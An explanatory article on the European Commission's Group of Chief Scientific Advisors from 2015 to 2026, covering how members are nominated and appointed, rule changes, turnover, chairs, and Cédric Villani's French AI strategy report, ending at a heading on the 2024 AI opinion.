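# Members of the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, 2015 to 2026

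## What the Group is and how its members are chosen

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors is a panel of five to seven scientists who advise the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, on any field of policy. In 2024, for example, the Group published advice on the use of AI in science. Its advice goes to the College of Commissioners, which is the European Commissioners acting together. Members work part-time and keep their posts at universities and research institutes. The Commission set up the panel in October 2015 as the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors and announced the first seven members that November. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *About the Advisors* currently lists seven members, the maximum.

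### From one adviser to seven

Before the Group, the Commission's president had a single Chief Scientific Adviser. Anne Glover, a molecular biologist, became the first to hold the post in 2012. Non-governmental organisations pressed for the post to be abolished during 2014, as Chemistry World reported, and the new president, Jean-Claude Juncker, did so that November. Paul Nurse, then head of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, and later a member of the Group, called this a "very backward step".

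Some of the opposition concerned secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory and Fondation Sciences Citoyennes, campaign groups that write about lobbying and the public's place in science, said Glover was not allowed to publish her advice to the president. They also thought an adviser with access to the president and no duty to publish could be used to bypass the EU's other scientific bodies. Fondation Sciences Citoyennes had campaigned against the post, so this is an opponent's account.

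Juncker asked Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, to work out a replacement. Moedas's staff compared national systems in the European Commission's *Strengthening Evidence Based Policy Making through Scientific Advice* (2015). They found that the single chief adviser model began in the United States and spread to Britain, Australia and New Zealand, while most countries use councils, committees, academies or a mixture. Even Britain has departmental advisers and a high-level committee alongside its chief adviser. The staff concluded that, because the Commission's questions cut across disciplines, the job should go to a committee of independent experts rather than "one single person with specialised expertise". The post had been gone for six months by then, so they were only designing its successor.

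Juncker announced the new system on 13 May 2015. James Wilsdon, a professor of science and democracy at the University of Sussex, told Chemistry World that he welcomed it "after six months in limbo", but thought its success would depend on who joined the panel and how it drew on expertise across Europe. The staff had planned for appointments in September and a first meeting in October, but the names were not announced until 10 November. ALLEA's *SAM High Level Group meets in Brussels for the first time* records that the seven members first met on 29 January 2016.

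### The three parts of the system

The Group is one of three parts of the Scientific Advice Mechanism (SAM), according to the European Commission's *About the advisors*. The other two are a secretariat in the Commission's research department and SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium that draws on more than 100 academies and learned societies.

A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned possible conflicts of interest among outside experts involved in the Group's 2018 advice on pesticide authorisation. The European Commission replied in its *Comments of the Commission on a request for information* (2019) that the Group's members are the "sole authors" of the advice. SAPEA supplies evidence by convening a working group of specialists, who usually write a peer-reviewed Evidence Review Report. That report may include options for action, but only the Group makes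 policy recommendations, which it publishes in a Scientific Opinion.

Well before the evidence review is finished, some members meet as a "co-ordination group" to discuss its scope and content, usually with the chair of the SAPEA working group and one or two of its specialists. Late in the drafting, the Group tests its main points with a "sounding board" of outside experts whom it selects. The secretariat organises all this and manages SAPEA's grant, which in the first round was 6 million euros over four years from November 2016. Because members can rely on the evidence review, they can take on questions outside their own fields.

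SAPEA started too late for the Group's earliest work. For the 2017 advice on cybersecurity and on new techniques in agricultural biotechnology, the academies nominated individual experts to contribute. SAPEA's evidence reviews began later that year with one on food from the oceans, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

Requests for advice go through the research commissioner, who consults the commissioner responsible for the subject, then writes the question and later passes back the answer. The Group's chair may also propose a topic. The two campaign groups thought the new reporting line offered some protection, because advisers who report to the research commissioner are harder to play off against other scientific bodies than an adviser who reports only to the president.

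### From nomination to appointment

The European Commission set the rules on membership in its decision *On the setting up of the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors* (16 October 2015), which it has since amended twice. Under the current text, selection starts with an open call for nominations on the EU's website, which must stay open for at least four weeks.

Scientists cannot nominate themselves. Moedas's staff set this rule in May 2015, and it still applied in the most recent calls. For the first round, the staff listed ten research organisations to consult and allowed for suggestions from others. Corporate Europe Observatory and Fondation Sciences Citoyennes objected because the Commission had invited BusinessEurope, the employers' lobby, to nominate candidates. In 2024 the Commission invited nominations from "public European science and research organisations", wording that excludes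 business lobbies.

According to the Royal Irish Academy's *Call for Nominations* (2020), each nomination needed a signed statement from the nominating organisation covering the candidate's career, major publications and prizes, any experience of advising governments, and details such as nationality and time spent abroad. Irish researchers who wanted the Academy's backing had just over three weeks, until 1 June, to send it a profile.

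The procedure had moved online by the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Open call to nominate scientists for membership* (2024), which ran from 20 August to 30 September. An organisation could nominate several people, with a separate form and letter for each. It first had to check that they were interested and available. Each nominee then received their own form to fill in.

The nominations go to the Identification Committee, an independent body that helps Commission officials evaluate them and draw up a short list, the names on which are confidential. Under the current text, the short list must cover "all fields of science relevant for Union policy making", but the members need only cover "a wide range" of fields between them. The two campaign groups criticised the "all fields" wording in 2015, pointing out that seven people could not cover every field.

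The research commissioner, a politician, then appoints members from the field narrowed by the independent Identification Committee. The commissioner may first ask the sitting Group what kind of candidate it needs, and may ask the Committee to check whether particular people are suitable and willing. The decision does not require the commissioner to follow a ranking, and it sets no rules about who sits on the Committee.

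Shortlisted candidates who are not appointed stay on a reserve list, from which the commissioner can replace members who leave. The 2020 call was meant to refill that list, first to replace two members whose mandates ended in November and then to fill later vacancies. Candidates already on the list in 2024 remain eligible until the end of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and the new nominees joined them. A scientist can therefore enter the Group years after being nominated, without a new call.

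### The criteria

Some of the criteria apply to each candidate, who must have an "undisputed reputation" as a research leader, a record of independence, and leadership experience in science or policy at European or world level.

The remaining criteria describe the panel as a whole, so a candidate's chances depend partly on who is already there. Together the members should cover the natural sciences, medicine, engineering, the social sciences, economics and the humanities. Between them they should also have experience of advising policy makers in a broad range of member states, experience of working in academies, universities or government advisory posts, and familiarity with law-making, data analysis and public communication. The decision calls for a balance of women and men and for "consideration" of younger leaders, but it sets no quota for sex, age, country or field. It allows members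 from outside the EU and describes their inclusion as potentially valuable. In the 2024 call the Commission also wanted candidates who work well in teams and believe in the values of the European Union.

The Commission looks for a spread of disciplines, but members "shall not perceive themselves as representatives of a discipline". The commissioner appoints them in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for a country or an employer either. The decision does not require the commissioner to replace a departing sociologist with another sociologist, or a Polish member with another Pole.

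Members must remain independent for as long as they serve. They declare their interests when they apply, and must report any conflict that arises later. The research department checks the declarations for conflicts, and the Commission publishes the declarations in its register of expert groups. A member who resigns, can no longer contribute effectively, or breaks the rules on independence or professional secrecy is no longer invited to meetings, and the Commission may appoint a replacement.

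### Terms, time and pay

An ordinary term lasts up to three years and can be renewed once, for a total of no more than five years. In practice, this means a three-year term followed by a two-year one. Eva Zažímalová and Eric Lambin, who joined in 2021, received this arrangement, according to Research Professional News' *Eva Zažímalová and Eric Lambin replace Paul Nurse and Carina Keskitalo*.

The chair and deputy chair may stay for up to seven years. The decision's preamble refers to an extension "for a second term", while its operative article allows two renewals, which would make three terms, but the seven-year maximum is the same in both.

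The Commission can ask members for up to 40 working days a year, and the chair and deputy for up to 60, counting both meetings and work at home. The decision provides for four to six meetings a year, though candidates in the 2020 call were told to expect at least six, each lasting a day or two and usually in Brussels. Members, who are not Commission employees, receive 450 euros for a full day and 225 for a half day or partial attendance, plus travel and subsistence. At that rate an ordinary member can earn at most 18,000 euros a year and a chair 27,000.

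### What the amendments of 2018 and 2023 changed

The Commission amended the decision on 5 April 2018 and again on 12 April 2023. SAM's secretariat compiled the current text for convenience, merging all three versions without marking which words came from which version. The separate decisions take legal precedence over it. Most of the changes can be dated from other documents of the period.

| Rule | Original decision, 2015 | Current text | Date of change |
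|---|---|---|---|
| Name | High Level Group of Scientific Advisors | Group of Chief Scientific Advisors | April 2018 |
| Ordinary term | Two and a half years, renewable once | Up to three years, renewable once, five years in all | April 2018 |
| Longest service for chair and deputy | Five years, as for other members | Seven years | April 2023 |
| Designation of chair and deputy | Every year | For up to their whole term of office | Probably April 2023 |
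| Size | Seven | Five to seven | 2018 or 2023 |

The Group's new name resulted from the 2018 amendment, according to EU Monitor's *Group of Chief Scientific Advisors*, which reproduces the Group's entry in the Commission's register.

The three-year term also dates from 2018. Corporate Europe Observatory and Fondation Sciences Citoyennes reported terms of two and a half years when the first members took office, and ERA Portal Austria's *Scientific Advice Mechanism* gives the same figure, taken from the Commission. By May 2020, the call that the Royal Irish Academy circulated had three-year terms and the five-year limit, and the 2018 amendment was the only one made in between. The change made little difference to the maximum time a member could serve, since two of the old terms also came to five years. It came at a convenient time, because the founding members' first terms, counted from the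 announcement of November 2015, would have run out in May 2018.

The seven-year limit for chairs dates from 2023. It cannot come from the first amendment, because the preamble clause justifying it refers to an EU financial regulation of July 2018, three months after that amendment. The 2020 call also still gave five years as the limit, with no exception for the chair. A neighbouring clause, which allows the Commission to convene meetings online, cites the Covid-19 pandemic, so it must also date from 2023.

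It is a little less certain when the Group stopped having to designate its chair and deputy every year. The decision still required this in January 2017, according to a Commission notice passed on by RI-LINKS2UA (2017), an EU project on research ties with Ukraine. The preamble covers the current rule and the seven-year limit in the same clause, which gives "continuity and building of experience" as the reason. That is good evidence that the yearly rule ended in 2023, but the 2018 amendment could have relaxed it first.

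The same notice describes a Group of seven and mentions no minimum. One of the amendments therefore seems to have added the minimum of five, which lets the Group continue when one or two members step down, but the European Commission's merged text doesn't show which one. The preamble's reason for the chair's 60 working days is in the clause that dates from 2023, although the figure was already in the 2020 call.

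## The founding members and the departures of 2016 to 2018

The first seven members came from 162 nominations by 74 organisations, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. The members of the Identification Committee were David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government; Rianne Letschert, a Dutch professor of international law; and António Vitorino, a Portuguese politician and former European commissioner. They gave Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, a short list at the end of October 2015, and he announced his choice on 10 November. The posts in this table come from the European Commission's *Commission launches new mechanism to strengthen scientific advice for policy making* (2015).

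| Member | Post in November 2015 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Janusz Bujnicki | Head of the bioinformatics and protein engineering laboratory at Warsaw's International Institute of Molecular and Cell Biology | Bioinformatics and synthetic biology |
| Pearl Dykstra | Professor, Erasmus University Rotterdam | Sociology |
| Elvira Fortunato | Professor, NOVA University, Lisbon | Materials science |
| Rolf-Dieter Heuer | Director-general of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva | Particle physics |
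| Julia Slingo | Chief scientist of the Met Office, Britain's weather service | Meteorology |
| Cédric Villani | Director, Henri Poincaré Institute, Paris | Mathematics |
| Henrik Wegener | Executive vice president and provost, Technical University of Denmark | Food safety and disease |

The four men and three women worked in seven different countries. Chemistry World reported that the committee had to balance nationality, field and sex while finding room for the more powerful member states, and that the home countries of all three committee members received seats. It did not allege favouritism, and Moedas made the final choice.

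### How the choice went down

In the weeks before the announcement, people in Brussels had joked that the members would be "seven dwarves" at the mercy of the officials who appointed them. Science|Business thought the members' reputations disproved this. It saw a risk instead that such well-known scientists would be independent enough to become targets for campaigners and lobbyists on subjects like genetically modified crops and animal testing, as Anne Glover had been. James Wilsdon, who had welcomed the new system in May, was pleased that several members had already worked between science and policy, but he told Chemistry World that they must not become "lapdogs of the commission".

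Annika Thies, who ran the Brussels office of the German research organisation Helmholtz, also discussed independence in *The council of wise women and men*. She did not expect the Group to be completely independent, because its secretariat was a department of the Commission and the staff were already looking for topics on which the Commission might need advice. But she trusted the members to stand up for themselves, and she took their workload of 40 days a year as a sign that the Commission wanted more than a "fig leaf". She was also relieved that it had resisted appointing 28 advisers, one for each member state at the time.

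Only one of the seven members had served on the informal advisory body of the Barroso years, according to EUobserver's *One Barroso-era advisor left on new EU science body*. Corporate Europe Observatory and Fondation Sciences Citoyennes approved that all seven were scientists, because the council that had worked with Glover included the chief executive of General Electric Europe. The two campaign groups called the announcement "good news in itself", though they complained about BusinessEurope's right to nominate.

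Their other objections concerned how the Group would work. They wanted members to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, as commissioners and senior officials do. The Commission replied that it would publish details of events it organised at which members met lobbyists, but left open whether members would have to report their own meetings. In correspondence with Corporate Europe Observatory on 17 November, it also promised the Group "a high degree of autonomy", including freedom to start work on its own initiative.

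The campaign groups also complained that the new system had no place for citizens. They proposed letting citizens and civil society put questions to the Group. They also wanted a citizens' convention to run alongside the Group whenever it was going to suggest policy options. Randomly chosen people would receive training on the subject and then work out a common position. The campaign groups recorded no reply to either proposal.

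### Slingo and Wegener

Wegener became chair and Fortunato deputy chair at the first meeting, in January 2016, according to ALLEA. While Wegener was chair, the Group published an explanatory note on the weedkiller glyphosate and a Scientific Opinion on measuring carbon dioxide emissions from cars. It also started work on four other subjects.

Slingo was the first to leave, retiring from the Group in November 2016. Carina Keskitalo, a professor of political science at Umeå University in Sweden, joined the same month.

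Wegener left to become rector of the University of Copenhagen, whose board chose him from 26 applicants, University Post's *New Rector* reported. He had studied food science and taken a doctorate in microbiology at an agricultural university that later merged with Copenhagen. He took office on 1 March 2017, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Rector to continue to 2025* (2021), and stayed until March 2025, as Heidelberg University notes in a profile of him.

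Heuer, who had finished at CERN by then, took over from Wegener as chair on 30 January 2017, and Wegener stayed on as a member until the end of February. Paul Nurse, director of the Francis Crick Institute in London and a winner of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, joined on 1 March, the day Wegener started in Copenhagen. Dykstra replaced Fortunato as deputy chair, although Fortunato remained a member. The Commission attributed the change of chair and deputy to a rule then in force, which required the Group to designate both every year.

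Moedas chose both Keskitalo and Nurse from the October 2015 short list that he had used to pick the original seven members, according to the Commission notice in RI-LINKS2UA's *New members appointed to High Level Group* (2017). He therefore did not need a new call for nominations. Science|Business had reported at the launch that the committee had also drawn up a reserve list of five candidates. Keskitalo, a political scientist, replaced a meteorologist, and Nurse, a biomedical scientist, replaced a specialist in food safety.

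### Villani's departure

Villani won a seat in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, on 18 June 2017. Ten days later, Moedas confirmed on Twitter that Villani would leave the Group, Research Professional News reported. Villani also gave up his post at the Henri Poincaré Institute, and said he hoped to work in parliament on the efficiency of France's research funders and the governance of its universities. Members of the Group must act independently, which would have been awkward for an elected politician, but in his message, as reported, Moedas only thanked Villani and wished him luck.

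He was due to leave in September. The seat then stayed empty for about eight months, until Nicole Grobert, a materials scientist at Oxford who later chaired the Group, joined in May 2018. The University of Oxford's *Prof Nicole Grobert appointed to European Commission’s Group of Chief Scientific Advisors* (2018) describes her as Villani's successor. It is unclear whether she too came from the 2015 short list. She had chaired the Young Academy of Europe, which contributes to SAPEA's work through a partner academy. The Young Academy of Europe's *Nicole Grobert joins Group of Chief Scientific Advisors* (2018) notes that she would now receive the kind of advice SAPEA supplies.

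Villani did work on one digital subject, cybersecurity, while he was a member. He, Heuer, Dykstra and Bujnicki were in charge of the Scientific Opinion, which the full Group endorsed, according to the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors' *Cybersecurity in the European Digital Single Market* (2017). Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, had asked for the advice in January 2016. The Group held a two-day workshop with about 50 experts in Vilnius that October, showed Ansip its preliminary findings in January 2017 and delivered the opinion on 24 March.

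The opinion contains ten recommendations. One is that the EU should keep its cryptographic standards up to date and reject "back doors", deliberate weaknesses that let a third party read encrypted data. Others include rewards for people who report software flaws responsibly and a right to opt out of profiling. None of the ten is about AI. Where experts disagreed or evidence was lacking, the four members and their colleagues recorded an observation instead of a recommendation. This partly addressed the two campaign groups' fear in 2015 that a search for consensus would hide scientific uncertainty.

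### The French AI report

Villani's next large task, a mission on a national AI strategy for France, began in September 2017, the month he was due to leave the Group. Édouard Philippe, the French prime minister, wanted the strategy by the end of that year. His office announced that he would hand Villani a mission letter at a ceremony in Paris on 8 September (Hôtel de Matignon, 2017). The mission took longer than Philippe had planned and ran until 8 March 2018.

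There is no good reason to treat the French mission as a continuation of Villani's work in Brussels. Villani (2018), in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that he was "not terribly surprised" to be asked. He had often spoken about AI in public lectures and to companies, and AI researchers had begun to cite his mathematical work on optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another. Gérard Longuet, president of OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, also attributed the choice to Villani's competence in the subject. Neither man mentioned the Group when explaining the choice. The biography of Villani in AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, an online edition of the report, lists his Fields Medal, his institute and his parliamentary posts, but not his time as a European adviser.

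His small full-time team included a computer scientist from the national research institute INRIA, several staff of the French Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. They collected ideas from hundreds of experts and, through an online platform, from thousands of members of the public. They also visited AI centres abroad, including Palo Alto, Beijing and Tel Aviv.

The report is dated 28 March 2018, according to Besse, Garivier and colleagues, in *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*. President Emmanuel Macron spoke about AI the next day at the Collège de France, where a summit marked the report's publication, as Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l’intelligence artificielle*, recounts. Its argument starts from dependence. The United States and China were investing far more than Europe, and a few large companies held most of the useful data. Villani thought that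 market forces alone would not keep France and Europe independent, and that trying to build a "European Google" was not necessarily the answer. He wanted the state to take a larger part, with proposals in six areas:

- **Data and industry.** Companies should pool data, with the state as a trusted go-between, and public authorities could in some cases force the release of data of public interest. Industrial policy should concentrate on health, transport, ecology, and defence and security.
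- **Research.** France should create a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, give researchers more computing power and make public research careers more attractive, because private and often foreign companies were recruiting its scientists every week.
- **Work.** The government should try out ways of anticipating the effects on jobs and of paying for retraining, and change education to make more room for creative skills.
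- **Ecology.** AI should help to save energy and resources, and developers should design it to use less energy itself.
- **Ethics.** Outsiders should be able to examine how algorithms reach their decisions, and designers should consider ethics from the start.
- **Inclusion.** More women should work in the digital sector, and AI should help to reduce social and economic inequality.

Macron announced the national strategy at the end of March 2018. Bertrand Pailhès, whom the government made national coordinator, reported on its progress eighteen months later in OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019). Villani, the office's first vice-president, also attended. He recalled that his report had asked for a coordinator across ministries, and said progress had been quick in some places and slow in others.

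The plan came with 1.5 billion euros of public money for 2018 to 2022, including about 700 million for research, about 400 million for the armed forces and about 290 million for the economy. The government originally set aside about a tenth for reforming public services, including health, though Pailhès said that projects in the administration had since outgrown the plan.

The government took up the research proposals most fully. Four interdisciplinary institutes were starting up in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and a new supercomputer, Jean Zay, had finished its tests. The government also aimed to double the number of AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year. But the new research chairs were worth between 250,000 and 1 million euros per researcher, while the best-known researchers in the United States and Canada could get 5 to 20 million. The government had also launched the Health Data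 Hub, a shared platform for health data.

Training was further behind. In September 2019 there was preparatory work but no complete plan of action. Pailhès said that more effort was needed on working conditions. He looked after ethics himself because no ministry was responsible for it.

### Whether the turnover showed a fault

Villani's departure was the third in under a year. Craig Nicholson asked in 2017 whether such setbacks pointed to a "system failure". He had some reason to ask, since three of the seven founders, including the chair, had left or were about to leave before their first terms ended.

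The three members left for different reasons. Slingo retired, Wegener became a rector and Villani entered parliament, and none of them is on record as blaming the Commission. Some turnover comes with appointing eminent scientists part-time, because they are likely to get other offers and will seldom turn down a post like Wegener's to remain advisers. Three departures in a year is a lot for a panel of seven, but too few to show that something was driving members out.

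The Group also kept working through the departures. It delivered its cybersecurity advice as planned in March 2017, less than four weeks after Wegener left. Allegra (2026), in *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions*, points out that members' appointments are not tied to a particular topic and that general scientific standing matters more than expertise in one subject. On that view, Keskitalo did not have to be a meteorologist to replace Slingo. By contrast, the old post of chief scientific adviser depended on one person, and nobody was left to give advice once Glover had gone.

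There is a stronger case that the process for replacing members was at fault. Moedas filled the first two vacancies without delay because he had a short list ready, but Villani's seat was empty from September 2017 to May 2018, even though the Commission had known since June that he was leaving. Choosing a chair and deputy every year did not help continuity. Both posts changed hands on the same day in January 2017, and Fortunato lost hers even though she was staying in the group.

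## Members and chairs from 2020 to 2026

After Nicole Grobert took Villani's seat in May 2018, the same seven people served together for two years. Since then members have mostly left because their terms ran out. The Commission therefore usually knew months or years ahead which seats it would have to fill, but it still left some empty.

### The replacements announced in April 2020

Janusz Bujnicki and Elvira Fortunato were due to leave by mid-May 2020. The Group discussed their successors in September 2019 and decided that outreach and communication skills would be important, according to minutes cited in Research Professional News' *Group also pondering how to serve new European Commission*.

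In April, Academia Europaea's *Éva Kondorosi MAE joins the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors* (2020) announced that Kondorosi, a Hungarian plant biologist, and Eugene Kennedy, an Irish physicist, would succeed Fortunato and Bujnicki for three years. Kennedy's university in Dublin, DCU, also announced his appointment in *Prof Eugene Kennedy appointed to EU Commission chief scientific adviser role* (2020).

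Kennedy does not seem to have taken up the post. The members' page in the Group's *Adaptation to Health Effects of Climate Change in Europe* (2020), dated 29 June, lists Bujnicki as a member until 15 May and Kondorosi as joining after him. It still includes Fortunato but not Kennedy. Kennedy is also missing from the November 2020 membership given in *How the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors works* (Tomellini, 2021), a set of slides from the Commission unit that supports the Group. Neither document gives a reason, so it is unclear whether Kennedy withdrew or the Commission changed its plans.

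In effect, Kondorosi replaced Bujnicki in mid-May 2020, and Fortunato stayed for another six months in the seat announced for Kennedy. The rules allowed this because her five years, counted from the announcement of November 2015, had not run out. Her staying also helped the Group, because she was one of three members in charge of the opinion on climate and health, with Grobert and Carina Keskitalo, who led the work. If Fortunato had left on time, she would have gone six weeks before they finished it.

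### Three new members and a new chair

Fortunato left in November 2020 together with Rolf-Dieter Heuer, the chair, and Pearl Dykstra, his deputy. On 16 November Mariya Gabriel, who had followed Moedas as research commissioner, appointed three people in their place, each for three years:

- **Maarja Kruusmaa**, professor of biorobotics and vice-rector for research at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia.
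- **Alberto Melloni**, professor of the history of Christianity at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy.
- **Nebojša Nakićenović**, a former professor of energy economics in Vienna and former deputy head of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria.

They joined through that year's open call. The Commission had opened the call expecting only two vacancies in November, those of Heuer and Dykstra, but Fortunato's seat also became vacant.

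According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced by the European Science Advisors Forum, the three new members would contribute to advice on biodegradable plastics, the energy transition and resilience to crises such as pandemics. The Group published its joint opinion on pandemics that same month and the one on plastics in December, so the new members can have had little influence on either. Handovers partway through an opinion are hard to avoid, because an opinion takes many months and members' terms do not follow the timetable of any one subject.

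The Group elects its own chair. At a meeting on 24 and 25 September 2020 it elected Grobert to succeed Heuer as chair, with Paul Nurse as deputy, according to Research Professional News' *Nicole Grobert set to lead Commission advisory group*. They took over in mid-November. Heuer, Dykstra and Fortunato were still members at the time of the election. Kruusmaa, Melloni and Nakićenović had not yet joined, so they had no vote.

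Both Grobert and Nurse worked in Britain, which had left the EU in January 2020. The University of Oxford's *Prof Grobert appointed Chair of European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors* called this "remarkable", though the rules allow members from outside the EU. Grobert is German-British, and Tomellini's slides list Germany beside her name. She was already leading the work on biodegradable plastics when her colleagues elected her chair.

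### May 2021

Nurse was deputy chair for six months. His mandate and Keskitalo's expired on 15 May 2021, and Gabriel appointed their successors the next day (European Office of Cyprus, *Commission appoints two new members to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors*, 2021). The new members were Eric Lambin, a geographer with posts at Louvain in Belgium and Stanford in California, and Eva Zažímalová, a plant physiologist who headed the Czech Academy of Sciences.

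The two departing members, Keskitalo and Nurse, had served four and a half years and a little over four years respectively, short of the five-year limit. The Commission can make an ordinary member's second term as short as it likes, and short second terms have been usual since 2020. Of the members who joined after the founding seven and have since left, only Grobert served for five years or more.

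It is unclear who followed Nurse as deputy chair.

### Why Grobert could stay for seven years

Grobert joined in May 2018. Under the rules at the time, she would have had to leave in May 2023, whether or not she was chair. On 12 April 2023, the Commission raised the limit for the chair and deputy to seven years, and she stayed until she reached it in May 2025. Those seven years would fit an initial term of three years and two renewals of two years each.

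The timing suggests that the Commission may have changed the rule for Grobert. Every other member in April 2023 had joined in 2020 or 2021 and could not have reached the five-year limit before May 2025, so nobody else stood to gain from the change until then. However, the decision does not name her, the Commission's stated reason was the general one of continuity and experience, and no official is on record as linking the change to her.

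The Commission also had a practical reason to keep Grobert. Kondorosi's three-year term was due to end in the same month, and if both women had left, the Group would have lost its chair and dropped to five members, the fewest the rules permit. It is reasonable to infer that Grobert's position at least influenced when the Commission acted.

### Empty seats in 2023 and 2024

Kondorosi left in 2023, most likely on 15 May, when her term ended. Naomi Ellemers, a social psychologist at Utrecht University, succeeded her. Ellemers's CV gives only the year she joined, 2023. *EU Scientific Advice Mechanism (External organisation)*, an entry in the university's research database, lists a Chief Scientific Advisor starting on 15 October 2023. The entry does not name the advisor, but Ellemers is the only member the Group has had from Utrecht.

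Based on those dates, the seat was empty for five months. Replacing Villani took eight months, but he left because he won an election. The five-month gap is harder to excuse because the Commission had known since 2020 when Kondorosi's term would end and had a reserve list to choose from.

Kruusmaa and Melloni left in 2024. Their original terms had ended in November 2023, so the Commission must have extended both, but neither served the full five years. The month they left is uncertain, but it was after the Group adopted its AI opinion in March 2024, because the Group had seven members then and could not have had that many without them. Academia Europaea's *Open call for nominations of outstanding scientists as candidates for membership*, a notice about the call for nominations that August, still describes a Group of seven. This is weak evidence that they were still members, because seven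 is the standard description of the Group even when seats are empty.

The Commission did not replace them until the following May. In the meantime the Group had five members, the legal minimum: Grobert, Ellemers, Lambin, Nakićenović and Zažímalová. The two vacancies fell in a busy period, in which the Group published advice on One Health governance (the joint handling of human, animal and environmental health) in November 2024 and on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet in December.

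The Commission could have filled the two seats sooner from the existing short list, but it may have preferred to wait for the nominations from the August call and make all its appointments together.

### The renewal of May 2025

On 16 May 2025 six new members joined at once, and Ellemers was the only one to stay. EU Reporter's *Renewal of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors* lists the newcomers and the posts they held:

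- **Adam Izdebski**, leader of a research group at the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology in Jena, Germany.
- **Martin Kahanec**, professor at the Central European University and the University of Economics in Bratislava, who also works at the Central European Labour Studies Institute there.
- **Rafał Łukasik**, director of research and innovation at the Łukasiewicz Centre in Warsaw, part of a Polish network of research institutes.
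- **Dimitra Simeonidou**, professor of high-performance networks at the University of Bristol.
- **Rémy Slama**, a researcher in environmental health at Inserm, the French medical research institute, and at the École normale supérieure in Paris.
- **Mangala Srinivas**, professor of cell biology and immunology at Wageningen University in the Netherlands.

Izdebski is a human ecologist and environmental historian, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Adam Izdebski appointed to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors* (2025). Srinivas works on imaging inside the living body and on nanoparticles that can track immune cells or deliver oxygen. Wageningen University & Research's *Mangala Srinivas appointed to Prestigious EU Science Advisory Role* (2025) describes her as the third person based in the Netherlands to serve. The first two were Dykstra and Ellemers.

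Term limits explain only the departure of Grobert, who had served the maximum seven years. Nakićenović could have stayed another six months, and Lambin and Zažímalová another year each. Keeping them would have given the newcomers more colleagues with experience of the Group, as in November 2020, when four of the seven members stayed on. Instead, a single member with nineteen months' service had to pass on how the Group worked. The secretariat's officials also provided some continuity, but they do not write the advice.

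Replacing almost everyone at once could cause the same difficulty again. A term lasts three years at most, so the first terms of all six will end by mid-May 2028. The current reserve list expires with Horizon Europe at the end of 2027. Unless the Commission renews most of the six or staggers their departures, it will need another call for nominations before then.

### The chairs after Grobert

Grobert was chair for four and a half years, longer than any other chair. Heuer held the post for nearly four years and Henrik Wegener for one. The European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2025) rounds Grobert's term up to five years in its introduction to an interview with her.

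Ellemers was the next chair. *Naomi Ellemers*, from the European Science-Media Hub, calls her a "member and former chair" but gives no dates. Since Grobert was chair until she left, Ellemers must have taken over in or after May 2025. She was an obvious choice, as the only member who had served before.

By November 2026, the Scientific Advice Mechanism listed Izdebski as chair and Srinivas as deputy chair. Ellemers therefore led the Group for eighteen months at most. The exact date of the handover and the reason for it are uncertain. There need not have been a dispute, since the rules let the Group choose a chair for less than a full term. Ellemers has remained a member. Izdebski had moved from Jena to the Institute of Advanced Studies at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, by November 2026.

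The seven members in November 2026 were the same as in May 2025. The Commission must have renewed Ellemers's mandate, because three years had passed since it began in October 2023. As an ordinary member, she can stay until October 2028. Izdebski and Srinivas could serve until May 2032 if they keep their present posts and the Commission renews their terms.

### Everyone who has served

Twenty-three people have been members. Kennedy would have been the twenty-fourth. The table counts the founding members from the announcement of November 2015.

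| Member | Field | Time in the Group | Chair or deputy chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janusz Bujnicki | Bioinformatics | November 2015 to May 2020 | |
| Pearl Dykstra | Sociology | November 2015 to November 2020 | Deputy, January 2017 to November 2020 |
| Elvira Fortunato | Materials science | November 2015 to November 2020 | Deputy, January 2016 to January 2017 |
| Rolf-Dieter Heuer | Particle physics | November 2015 to November 2020 | Chair, January 2017 to November 2020 |
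| Julia Slingo | Meteorology | November 2015 to November 2016 | |
| Cédric Villani | Mathematics | November 2015 to September 2017 | |
| Henrik Wegener | Food safety and disease | November 2015 to February 2017 | Chair, January 2016 to January 2017 |
| Carina Keskitalo | Political science | November 2016 to May 2021 | |
| Paul Nurse | Genetics and cell biology | March 2017 to May 2021 | Deputy, November 2020 to May 2021 |
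| Nicole Grobert | Nanomaterials | May 2018 to May 2025 | Chair, November 2020 to May 2025 |
| Éva Kondorosi | Plant biology | May 2020 to 2023, probably May | |
| Maarja Kruusmaa | Biorobotics | November 2020 to 2024 | |
| Alberto Melloni | History of Christianity | November 2020 to 2024 | |
| Nebojša Nakićenović | Energy economics | November 2020 to May 2025 | |
| Eric Lambin | Geography and sustainability | May 2021 to May 2025 | |
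| Eva Zažímalová | Plant physiology | May 2021 to May 2025 | |
| Naomi Ellemers | Social psychology | Since October 2023 | Chair for a time between May 2025 and November 2026 |
| Adam Izdebski | Environmental history | Since May 2025 | Chair by November 2026 |
| Martin Kahanec | Labour economics | Since May 2025 | |
| Rafał Łukasik | Applied research and innovation | Since May 2025 | |
| Dimitra Simeonidou | Communication networks | Since May 2025 | |
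| Rémy Slama | Environmental health | Since May 2025 | |
| Mangala Srinivas | Cell biology and immunology | Since May 2025 | Deputy by November 2026 |

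## The members behind the 2024 AI opinion and the fields they represented

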